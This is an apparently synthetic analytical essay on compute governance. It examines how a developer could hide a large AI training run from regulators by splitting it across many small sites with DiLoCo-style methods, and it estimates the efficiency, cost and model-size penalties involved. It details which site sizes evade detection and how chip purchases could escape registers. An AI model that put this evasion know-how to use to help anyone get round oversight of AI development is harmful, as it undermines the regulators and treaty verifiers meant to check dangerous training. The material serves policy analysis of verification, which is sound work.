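# The trade-off between stealth and training efficiency for a developer evading compute oversight

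## What compute oversight watches and what an evader has to hide

Compute oversight is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, used to make it. A government or treaty body sets a computation threshold, imposes duties or a ban on models above it, and then has to find out who has exceeded it. An evader is a company, group or state that trains such a model while hiding it from the regulator or verifier. It can break the work into small pieces, stretch it over years or buy its machines quietly. Each method makes the work harder to see in one respect, but makes training slower or more expensive, or the model worse. Several also involve more people and sites, which can expose the evader.

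### Why training is easy to see

A model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During a training run, chips process the data in batches and adjust the parameters after each batch so that the model fits the data a little better. A run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on numbers with decimals. The total is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

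Training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study based on a simulator of distributed training. By the formula, that corresponds to about 16 trillion training tokens. A single Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used for comparison, would take about 1,200 years to do that much computation at full speed. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s.

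Those chips sit together because each needs the others' updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, and longer cables with more connections add delay. Links inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits a second or more, over a thousand times the average American household's download speed. One building also needs only one repair crew. But keeping the chips together makes the site large. The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) equates with the supply of about 80,000 households.

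*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard argument for regulating compute: training needs bulky physical facilities that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to the chips, and operations can be counted. Data and algorithms lack these properties.

Detection gets worse quickly as buildings shrink, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites by H100-equivalents, each the computing power of a single H100. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and sheds heat through cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the site fits in a 12-metre container. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.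 Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better, but there is little doubt that smaller sites are harder to detect.

### Rules on models and rules on hardware

Regulators can attach duties to the model or to the hardware. A compute threshold triggers obligations, or a ban, when a model is trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Cluster registration requires anyone holding a group of chips above a set size to report it, whatever the chips are doing.

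The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training one costs tens of millions. Models above it count as posing "systemic risk", and their makers have to test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Lighter duties start at 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission treats a language-generating model as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can apply before the training run ends.

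These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission could enforce them, including with fines, only from 2 August 2026, and that by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reporting, and it forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. Rahman described it as current law in May 2026.

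So the European and Californian rules register models. Neither makes anyone declare a building full of chips.

The United States briefly had a rule of that sort. Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) and on clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. The sources differ on how fast the links between chips had to be for a cluster to count. Ansari gives 100 gigabits a second, while Rahman, who reads the order together with the Commerce Department's proposed rule for carrying it out, gives 300.

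The strictest scheme by far is a treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Led by the United States and China, it would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23. Every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into declared facilities within 120 days. States would file a register of locations, chip types and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

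| Rule | Line for a model | Line for a group of chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none | in force; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | none | enacted September 2025; current law in May 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biological data) | 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s | revoked January 2025 |
| Treaty draft of Scher and colleagues | monitoring from 10^22, ban above 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | proposal |

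Some other proposals set different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed international agreements and found that only four name a threshold, with outright bans starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

What an evader has to hide depends on the kind of rule in force. The European, Californian and former federal rules all rely on developers to report their own compute, and Ansari finds that none of these jurisdictions has set up an independent technical way to check the reported figure. Where self-reporting is the only oversight, a dishonest developer has little reason to spread its training across several sites, because it can train in an ordinary data centre and understate its compute or not report it.

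A developer has reason to scatter its chips once someone is counting hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a verifier's job into two tasks. The verifier has to check that declared uses of compute are what their owners claim. It also has to establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres, hidden ones or large scattered collections of chips.

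### One model on many sites

The treaty draft's 16-chip registration line is based on how long training would take with so few chips. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, nearly two years for 10^24, about 19 years for 10^25 and close to two centuries for 10^26. A single site below the line is therefore too slow to train a new model far above the ban. It could still break the draft's lower limits, passing the monitoring line in about a week and the 10^23 limit on further training of existing models in about ten weeks.

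Limits on large new models work only while small sites cannot train one together. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues more generally that training thresholds hold only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. Low-communication training, a family of methods of which DiLoCo is the best known, weakens the first condition by letting separate sites train one model while rarely exchanging updates.

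Picture four sites. Each holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and at the start of a round the four replicas are identical. Each site takes its own share of the data and trains alone for H steps, say 20. Now there are four slightly different models. Every site works out how far its parameters have moved since the round began and sends that change to the others. They average the four changes, add the average to the common starting point, and begin the next round from the same model again. With K sites, starting parameters θ and site k ending its solo stretch at θₖ, the simplest version is

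θ(new) = θ + (1/K) × [(θ₁ − θ) + (θ₂ − θ) + … + (θ_K − θ)]

The synchronization interval, H, is the number of training steps each copy of the model takes before the copies synchronize. H = 1 is ordinary data-parallel training, which large data centres already use. With H = 20, the copies synchronize a twentieth as often. Raising H lets the sites train together without expensive links, but the copies diverge while they train separately, so the averaged model learns less from each operation than it would in a single-site run.

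Published runs have shown that these methods work at modest scale. Kryś and colleagues report that the methods often cut the intensity of synchronization by up to a factor of 500, and that start-ups have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections. In one of those runs, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronized once every 38 minutes. The largest published DiLoCo-type run that Rahman knew of in May 2026 had 72.7 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the treaty draft's ban threshold and a twentieth of the EU threshold, so claims about hidden runs above those thresholds are extrapolations.

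INTELLECT-1 also differs from a hidden run in who supplies the compute. Kryś and colleagues classify training by the number of contributors and locations. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates many locations, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the compute and no central body coordinates them; their example is INTELLECT-1. (Usage varies, and Transformer calls the one-company case "decentralized".) Decentralised training raises a separate worry that nobody can switch it off. But a project that recruits strangers over the internet is hard to keep secret, so the evader that matters here is a single owner with many sites.

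Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training job into parts small enough to escape a reporting rule. The name echoes the offence of splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. As with deposits, splitting a run creates no legal loophole under either the European rule or the treaty draft. The European duty still applies when ten sites work on one model, because their combined FLOP all go into that model. Under the treaty draft, chips count as one cluster, wherever they are, if their owner has networked them "to perform workloads together". Splitting only helps the evader avoid using a large building that would have revealed the run.

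### What each choice hides and what it costs

An evader has five main settings to adjust.

- Smaller sites lose the cooling plant and the power draw that mark a data centre from outside. They also hold less memory, which limits the size of the model, and the evader needs more of them.
- More sites add computing power without enlarging any one building. Somebody has to rent, equip and repair each of them, and Rahman reckons that exposure to informers grows in proportion to their number. Averaging over more replicas also wastes more of the computation.
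- Rarer synchronization lets the sites manage with ordinary connections, so that there is no new fibre for anyone to notice. The replicas drift further apart between exchanges, and the evader makes up for the loss with extra chips or extra time.
- A longer run reaches the same total with fewer chips, hence with fewer sites and a smaller bill. It also gives employees more months in which to talk and inspectors more months in which to call.
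- Off-the-books hardware keeps the purchase out of sales records and chip registers. The buyer can expect to pay a price premium over the open market, and has to trust a seller who knows about the deal.

These settings conflict because using fewer sites makes the run longer. At full speed and with no losses, a 10^25 FLOP run on sites of 16 H100s each would take about two years with ten sites and six months with forty. In Rahman's simulator, which accounts for losses, finishing within about two years takes 34 sites, even with the chips running in a faster, lower-precision mode.

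A developer could also leave the chips in a declared data centre and disguise the training run as ordinary use of finished models, but the strongest such attack in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

None of the five settings reduces how much computing the model needs, and splitting the run raises it. This is the main point of the reply that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two compute governance researchers, gave to Transformer. Only around a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model, so a government can track chip purchases instead of buildings, however many buildings hold the chips. Ownership records are fairly good. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, although it could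 place only 15% in identified facilities.

For frontier runs, the reply seems right to me because there are too few buyers for an evader to hide among. It is much weaker for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a threshold that two 16-chip sites exceed in Rahman's simulator. Thousands of organisations could afford two such sites, and on the order of a million chips have no traced owner.

To compare such cases one needs a common price. The concealment ratio is the cost of a hidden run divided by the cost of the same run in one open data centre:

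concealment ratio = cost of the hidden run ÷ cost of the same run in one open data centre

A scattered run wastes part of its operations, so "the same run" has to mean the same useful training. Local-equivalent compute is the amount of compute in a single data centre that would do as much useful training as the dispersed run. Rahman estimates that for 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, distribution over connections of 100 megabits a second multiplies the hardware cost by about three. That figure assumes ordinary hardware prices and excludes any premium for untraceable chips, as well as the wages and rents of a few dozen sites, so three is a low estimate of the full ratio.

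If a hidden training run costs three times as much as an open one, how a developer weighs that cost depends on the rule. Under a reporting requirement, the developer can still train openly, so evasion means paying for the equivalent of two extra runs to avoid some paperwork and scrutiny. If the run is banned, the developer cannot lawfully train the model and weighs paying three times as much against having no model.

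## The training efficiency lost by splitting a run across sites

In Rahman's simulator, the 34 sites that reach 10^25 FLOP within two years turn only 37% of their computation into useful training. They therefore have to perform about 2.7 times as many operations as a single data centre would, which accounts for most of the threefold hardware cost. The 37% figure comes from formulas fitted to published experiments, nearly all of them on models far smaller than any that would concern a regulator.

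### One round of DiLoCo

In the four-site example above, the sites averaged their changes and added the average to the common starting point. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, kept that outline and put a second optimizer at the end of each round. (An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes.) Each replica trains alone for H steps as before, using AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. The M replicas then combine their work in three steps:

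1. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, Δₘ = θ − θₘ. An ordinary gradient gives the direction of change that one batch of data calls for. This difference sums up H batches, so researchers call it a pseudo-gradient.
2. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
3. The outer optimizer applies the average to θ, and every replica copies the result.

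The outer optimizer uses momentum, which means that it remembers the direction of earlier rounds. In simplified form,

v(new) = μ × v + Δ

θ(new) = θ − r × v(new)

where v is a decaying sum of past updates, μ is usually 0.9 and r is the outer learning rate, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8 in most of the experiments below. Setting μ to 0 and r to 1 gives back plain averaging. With momentum, a direction that many rounds agree on builds up, while movements that point one way in one round and the opposite way in the next cancel out. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers, including plain averaging, and a variant called Nesterov momentum gave the best results.

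In the main DiLoCo experiment, a model of 150 million parameters that had already trained for 24,000 steps was trained for 64,000 more on eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps. Its final perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts unseen text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a conventional run that used the same compute and data but synchronized at every step.

So DiLoCo did better while communicating 500 times less. Letting one worker take eight times as many steps in a row also uses eight times the compute. That run reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. An evader in no hurry would get more from each operation by using few sites for a long time.

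### Three losses multiplied together

Rahman sums up the waste in an efficiency factor, η, between 0 and 1:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

The three parts account for infrequent synchronization, compressed updates and divergence between the replicas. A fourth applies when the model is too big for any single site and one copy has to be split across several.

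| Useful training achieved | Sites | Steps between synchronizations (H) | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 18 | 0.80 |
| 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP (about DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 19 | 0.60 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 19 | 0.37 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (about GPT-4) | 101 | 19 | 0.26 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 19 | 0.15 |

Each row shows the configuration with the cheapest hardware for its target in Rahman's simulator. Efficiency falls so far because, up to a point, adding inefficient sites costs less than avoiding the inefficiency. Going from 34 sites to 101 triples the hardware but only doubles the useful training. The last row's count of 625 sites is high partly because it uses older, slower chips than the others. For still larger runs, the cheapest arrangement is for pairs of sites to hold one copy of the model between them and synchronize every three steps, and η recovers to about 0.4.

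**Rare synchronization.** Rahman models this loss as

η_H = 1 − α × log10(H)

where α shrinks as the model grows. For a model of 250 billion parameters α is about 0.05. With H = 50 the logarithm is 1.7, the loss is 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.085, and η_H is about 0.91. Raising H tenfold, to 500, would cost only another five percentage points, because the loss grows with the logarithm of H. In the runs that Rahman models, it comes to between 2% and 10%.

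The penalty also rose slowly with H in the 2023 experiments. When Douillard and colleagues raised H from 50 to 1,000, cutting communication to a twentieth, perplexity rose by 2.9%. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) varied H from 1 to 300 on several model sizes and found that the penalty from a larger H was smaller for larger models. H = 1 did worst in their tests, although Rahman's formula gives it a penalty of zero. Their H = 1 runs don't quite match the formula's case, because they still applied the outer momentum after every step, and an evader on slow connections would not choose H = 1 anyway.

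Two of Rahman's configurations give another reason to doubt that η_H captures all the efficiency lost to infrequent synchronization. Both have 34 sites and the same model, and they differ only in connection speed and in H. Overall efficiency is 0.370 in the configuration with H = 19 and 0.364 in the one with H = 20. That drop is more than ten times what the formula for η_H gives, so the replica-divergence factor probably also gets worse as sites train longer between synchronizations.

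**Compressed updates.** Here Rahman relies on Covenant-72B, the 72.7-billion-parameter run mentioned earlier. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants cut each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each number's value and 12 bits for its position. This shrank each block from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept what they had not sent and added most of it to later updates, a technique known as error feedback.

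Rahman had assumed 16-fold compression, but after Covenant-72B the simulator's default became 150-fold, with η_comp at 0.99. That 1% loss is more a judgement than a measurement, because nobody trained the same model without compression for comparison. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, found that rounding every number to 4 bits did no harm to a model of 500 million parameters, but that leaving numbers out made it significantly worse. Covenant-72B left out more than 98% of the numbers, and error feedback probably limited the damage. The exact loss matters little here, because even a 5% loss would only reduce overall efficiency at 10^25 FLOP from 0.37 to about 0.355.

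**Replica divergence.** This is the loss that decides the total. In Rahman's runs η_rep ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.

### Why averaging many replicas wastes work

Suppose eight sites start a round from the same model and each trains its own replica for 19 steps. Much of what the replicas learn is the same, because the model makes the same obvious errors on every site's data. Averaging eight identical corrections gives no more progress than one site would have made alone. If one replica learns something that is absent from the other seven sites' data, the average moves only an eighth of the way towards it.

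Conventional training also averages across replicas, but after every step, so each correction builds on the last one. Replicas that train separately for 19 steps are correcting outdated versions of the model. They can also reach incompatible solutions. Rahman compares this to two replicas descending parallel valleys, where averaging their positions puts the model on the hill between them.

In the 2023 experiments, adding replicas brought diminishing returns. Douillard and colleagues kept the number of steps per replica fixed, so total compute grew in proportion to the number of replicas. Going from one replica to eight lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.08. Going from eight to 64, another eightfold increase in compute, lowered it only to 14.95. Some of that flattening would have happened in a single data centre too, since a model of 150 million parameters can benefit from only so much data,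 and there was no conventional run at 64 times the compute for comparison.

Charles and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which they fixed the model size and the amount of data, at 20 tokens per parameter, and varied only the number of replicas, with H at 30. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size in each case. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table shows how much the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting held-out text, differed from that of conventional training.

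| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | – |

Adding replicas made the result worse at every model size, though generally by less for larger models. Rahman's explanation for this difference is that a model with more parameters has more directions in which to move, so its replicas follow more similar paths. Douillard and colleagues similarly suggested in 2023 that the replicas of a large model interfere less with each other when averaged. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is much more than a hypothesis.

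Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so closing even a 1% gap in loss takes substantially more compute. In the fits of Charles and colleagues, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.095. Since the data grow in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, and loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.048. Closing the 1.1% gap for eight replicas of a 2.4-billion-parameter model therefore takes 1.011^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.25 times the compute, which means that about a fifth of the replicas' work is wasted.

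Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a higher penalty from the same experiments: training with eight replicas takes 1.5 times as much compute as training with one. The estimate is higher partly because its baseline is DiLoCo with a single replica, which did slightly better than conventional training at every model size. If each further eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute as training at one.

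The same rule gives a twofold penalty at 34 sites, or an efficiency of 0.50. Rahman's estimate is more pessimistic, since an overall efficiency of 0.37 implies a replica factor of about 0.4 after removing the other two losses. The smallest run in the simulator uses two sites and has an overall efficiency of 0.80, which implies a loss of about 14% from divergence alone, whereas Charles and colleagues found no loss with two replicas at 2.4 billion parameters or more. An evader who only wants to pass the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP may therefore waste very little compute.

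Two further results from Charles and colleagues help an evader. Training with replicas works with larger batches than conventional training does, so a run can use more chips at once and take fewer sequential steps. Its performance relative to conventional training also stayed essentially the same when they trained on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of data, with up to four replicas. The second result helps a developer whose sites are too small for a big model and who has to train a small one for longer.

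### Newer methods and the largest run

In the original DiLoCo, all sites stop at the end of a round and wait for the updates to arrive. Streaming DiLoCo, the 2025 version, has them exchange the model in fragments, a few layers at a time, and continue training while a fragment is in transit. It also rounds the updates to 4 bits. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues used it to train a model of one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens and reached the same loss as conventional training, 2.45. The sites exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. However, the test used only two replicas, the number at which divergence does the least harm to training.

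The parts of the method also seem to depend on each other, so an evader cannot assume that savings reported separately will combine. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) rebuilt the overlap between training and communication without the fragments, after checking details with the method's inventors. Its 1.5-billion-parameter models became unstable, and training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and 500 with another.

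Sites also lose time waiting for each other when some fail or run slowly. Rahman assumes that all sites finish each round together, which is unlikely for a few dozen improvised server rooms. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require this. Each group of chips trains continuously and sends fragments of its model to a central synchronizer. After a short grace period, the synchronizer merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data.

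Researchers at Google tested this with eight groups and models of up to 9 billion parameters, and found performance comparable to conventional training. In one test they simulated the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, each breaking down once a year on average. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful steps and the conventional one 58%, while average scores on text benchmarks were practically equal, at 69.8 and 69.7. When the groups used different types of chip, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 without the grace period, but only to 37.0 with it.

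Covenant-72B comes closest to the conditions a hidden run would face, because its participants used ordinary internet connections. An average of 16.9 participants, and at most 20, contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round they trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds. They therefore spent 94.5% of the time computing, compared with about 82% for the earlier INTELLECT-1 run, whose model was a seventh of the size.

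The 94.5% is the share of time in which the chips were busy, so it includes the computation that averaging then wasted. Measuring that waste would require a conventional run on the same data, and there was none at that size. Lidin and colleagues instead compared their model with published ones and found it broadly competitive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 80.6%, against 84.3% for Llama 2.

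Lidin and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fully controlled. It favours their model in one respect, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and training data and recipes have improved since. Rahman nevertheless counts the result as validation of the simulator at this scale. The result shows that about 20 sites can train a respectable model of this size over the internet, but not whether their efficiency was 0.4 or 0.8.

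### Whether the damage shows up later

All the efficiency estimates so far are based on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further on dialogues and exercises to make it useful. A flaw that hardly affects text prediction might still matter in that second phase.

Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) reported such a flaw in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* They used nanochat, a small open-source chatbot project, to train three versions of a model with about 550 million parameters. The first was trained conventionally throughout. The second was trained with DiLoCo throughout, using eight workers and H = 100 in pretraining. The third was pretrained with DiLoCo and then trained conventionally.

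After pretraining, the DiLoCo model scored moderately lower than the conventional model on a combined benchmark, 0.179 against 0.207. The gap was much larger after the later phases. The conventional model then scored 33% on MMLU, while both models pretrained with DiLoCo scored about 25%, the expected score from guessing among four answers. On a combined chat benchmark, the conventional model scored 0.119 and the other two scored 0.016 and 0.014.

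Acker and colleagues conclude that the replicas had diverged in how they represent language, and that averaging them did damage that later training could not repair. If this held for large models, a developer could not pretrain in hiding and then fix the model in one good data centre. Rahman's efficiency figures would also be too high, since they are based only on the loss at the end of pretraining.

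However, the evidence for that is thin, because it comes from one small model whose training seems to have gone badly before the later phases began. Its pretraining loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the conventional model's, whereas Charles and colleagues found a gap of 0.045 with the same model size and number of replicas. Charles and colleagues used different data and a shorter interval of 30 steps, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap three or four times as large suggests poor settings. Acker and colleagues took their settings from Charles and colleagues but used an additional inner optimizer, Muon, for which nobody had tuned those settings. They think that the higher loss held back the later phases, and that the effect would shrink in larger models but not disappear.

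Results from larger runs suggest otherwise. Covenant-72B did not collapse during fine-tuning and scored 67.4% on MMLU afterwards. It scored higher than the chat version of Llama 2 on a test of instruction following (64.7% against 40.7%) but lower on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0% against 63.2%). Decoupled DiLoCo, a Google paper, also states that its method does not hinder later training. A general inability to learn from fine-tuning now looks unlikely, though a smaller lasting weakness would be hard to detect in such loose comparisons.

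The later phases are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts. A site that does only this has to receive an updated copy of the model occasionally and send back text, but it never has to exchange pseudo-gradients with the other sites. Epoch AI notes that the copy can be two to five steps out of date, so sites can keep working while the next one downloads.

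The largest dispersed run of this type in Epoch AI's review, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 sites to produce attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. These sites supplied four times as much compute as the machines doing the training. Epoch AI does not quantify how much less communication this required than pretraining. Prime Intellect, the company behind the run, trained its more ambitious successor in a central facility, which suggests that dispersal was still a handicap for a developer free to use a single site.

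### Estimates far beyond the experiments

Rahman acknowledges that the formulas' central parameters come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 replicas. The simulated runs extrapolate from these by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of replicas. Rahman describes the extrapolations as typically pessimistic. Compression, for example, was assumed to be 16-fold but has since reached 150-fold in practice.

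The most important assumption is that divergence keeps shrinking as models grow, because a run with hundreds of replicas is only tolerable if it does. The evidence is mixed. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, using models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Extended to 10 billion, those curves predicted that four replicas would beat conventional training by roughly 0.4%. In the actual run, four replicas ended 0.29% behind, a wider gap than at 4 billion. This was a single run with predicted settings, and better tuning might have closed the gap. Still, the trend failed at the first step beyond the data it was fitted to, and Rahman's run at 10^25 FLOP uses a model 16 times larger again.

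How much this matters depends on the size of the hidden run. For 10^24 FLOP, Rahman's evader trains a model of 91 billion parameters on two sites. Covenant-72B was nearly that large and had ten times as many participants at its peak, so the main extrapolation is to a longer run. At 10^25 FLOP, the evader needs 34 replicas of a model about twice the size of Covenant-72B and performs more than 50 times as many operations as Covenant-72B's training run did. A run of that size is unlikely to fail outright, but its efficiency could easily be a third higher or lower than 0.37.

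The estimates near the top of the table are much less precise. No published pretraining run has used close to 625 replicas. Epoch AI's rule that efficiency falls by a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in replicas would give about 0.28 at that scale. That is nearly twice Rahman's 0.15, even though both estimates start from the experiments of Charles and colleagues. If the higher figure is right, an evader could match Llama 3.1 with little more than half as many sites as Rahman's figure implies.

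## How small sites limit the size of the model

A site can train a full replica only if the replica fits in its chips' memory. For each parameter, the chips have to store the current value, the latest gradient and the running averages that AdamW uses, some of them at high precision. In Rahman's configurations, this takes 14 to 16 bytes per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, enough for a model of about 91 billion parameters at 14 bytes each.

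The draft treaty's registration threshold counts computing speed but not memory, so an evader can fit a larger model at an unregistered site by choosing chips with more memory relative to their speed.

| Site just under the line | Memory | Model in Rahman's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 91 billion parameters |
| 16 GH200s (an H100-class chip with more memory) | 2,304 GB | 160 billion |
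| 50 A100s (an older, slower chip) | 4,000 GB | 250 billion |

The A100 lacks the 8-bit floating-point mode that the H100 and GH200 use in Rahman's runs, so the third site, which uses A100s, performs half as many operations per second as the other two. Rahman's simulator still selects that site for the run that matches Llama 3.1 because of the site's memory.

Adding sites doesn't raise the cap on model size, because each new site holds another copy of the same model. Rahman's runs with 7, 34 and 101 sites all train a model with 160 billion parameters. The extra sites only let the model train on more text.

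The cap is especially tight for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token but have to keep all of them in memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token. At 14 bytes per parameter, training it takes about 9,400 GB of memory, so a single copy would need five GH200 sites. The seven-site run in Rahman's table matches DeepSeek-V3's compute, but none of the seven sites could hold the model.

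### The balance between parameters and data

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with as much compute as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher.

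"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP should train a model with about 280 billion parameters on 5.9 trillion tokens, and that a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP should train one with a trillion parameters on 21 trillion tokens. An evader with small sites has to overtrain, which means using fewer parameters and more tokens than is optimal for the same compute.

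Rahman accounts for this with a second factor, χ:

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

The number of tokens follows from the formula for training compute. It has to use the operations that the chips actually perform, because a replica reads its text whether or not averaging later wastes the result:

tokens = (local-equivalent compute ÷ η) ÷ (6 × parameters)

For the 34-site run, 10^25 ÷ 0.37 gives 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Dividing that by 6 × 160 billion parameters gives about 28 trillion tokens, or 176 per parameter. The table shows the same calculation for Rahman's other runs.

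| Local-equivalent FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | χ | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | 91 billion | 3 trillion | 33 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.4 × 10^24 | 160 billion | 6 trillion | 37 | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 160 billion | 28 trillion | 176 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 160 billion | 85 trillion | 530 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 250 billion | 166 trillion | 665 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
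| 10^26 | 180 billion | 235 trillion | 1,307 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At the treaty draft's ban threshold, the memory cap barely reduces quality-adjusted compute. At larger scales, it removes most of the benefit of extra hardware. Going from 34 sites to 101 doubles local-equivalent compute but raises quality-adjusted compute by only about a fifth. The 10^26 FLOP run produces a model that a single data centre could match with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4.

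The reason lies in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated it as

loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The constant is the loss that no model can avoid. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, and more data does nothing for the term with N in it. For 160 billion parameters and 28 trillion tokens they come to 0.061 and 0.025, so most of the remaining loss is due to the small model. A balanced model of about 400 billion parameters could reach the same total after 7 trillion tokens, with 62% of the operations. That agrees closely with Rahman's χ of 0.63.

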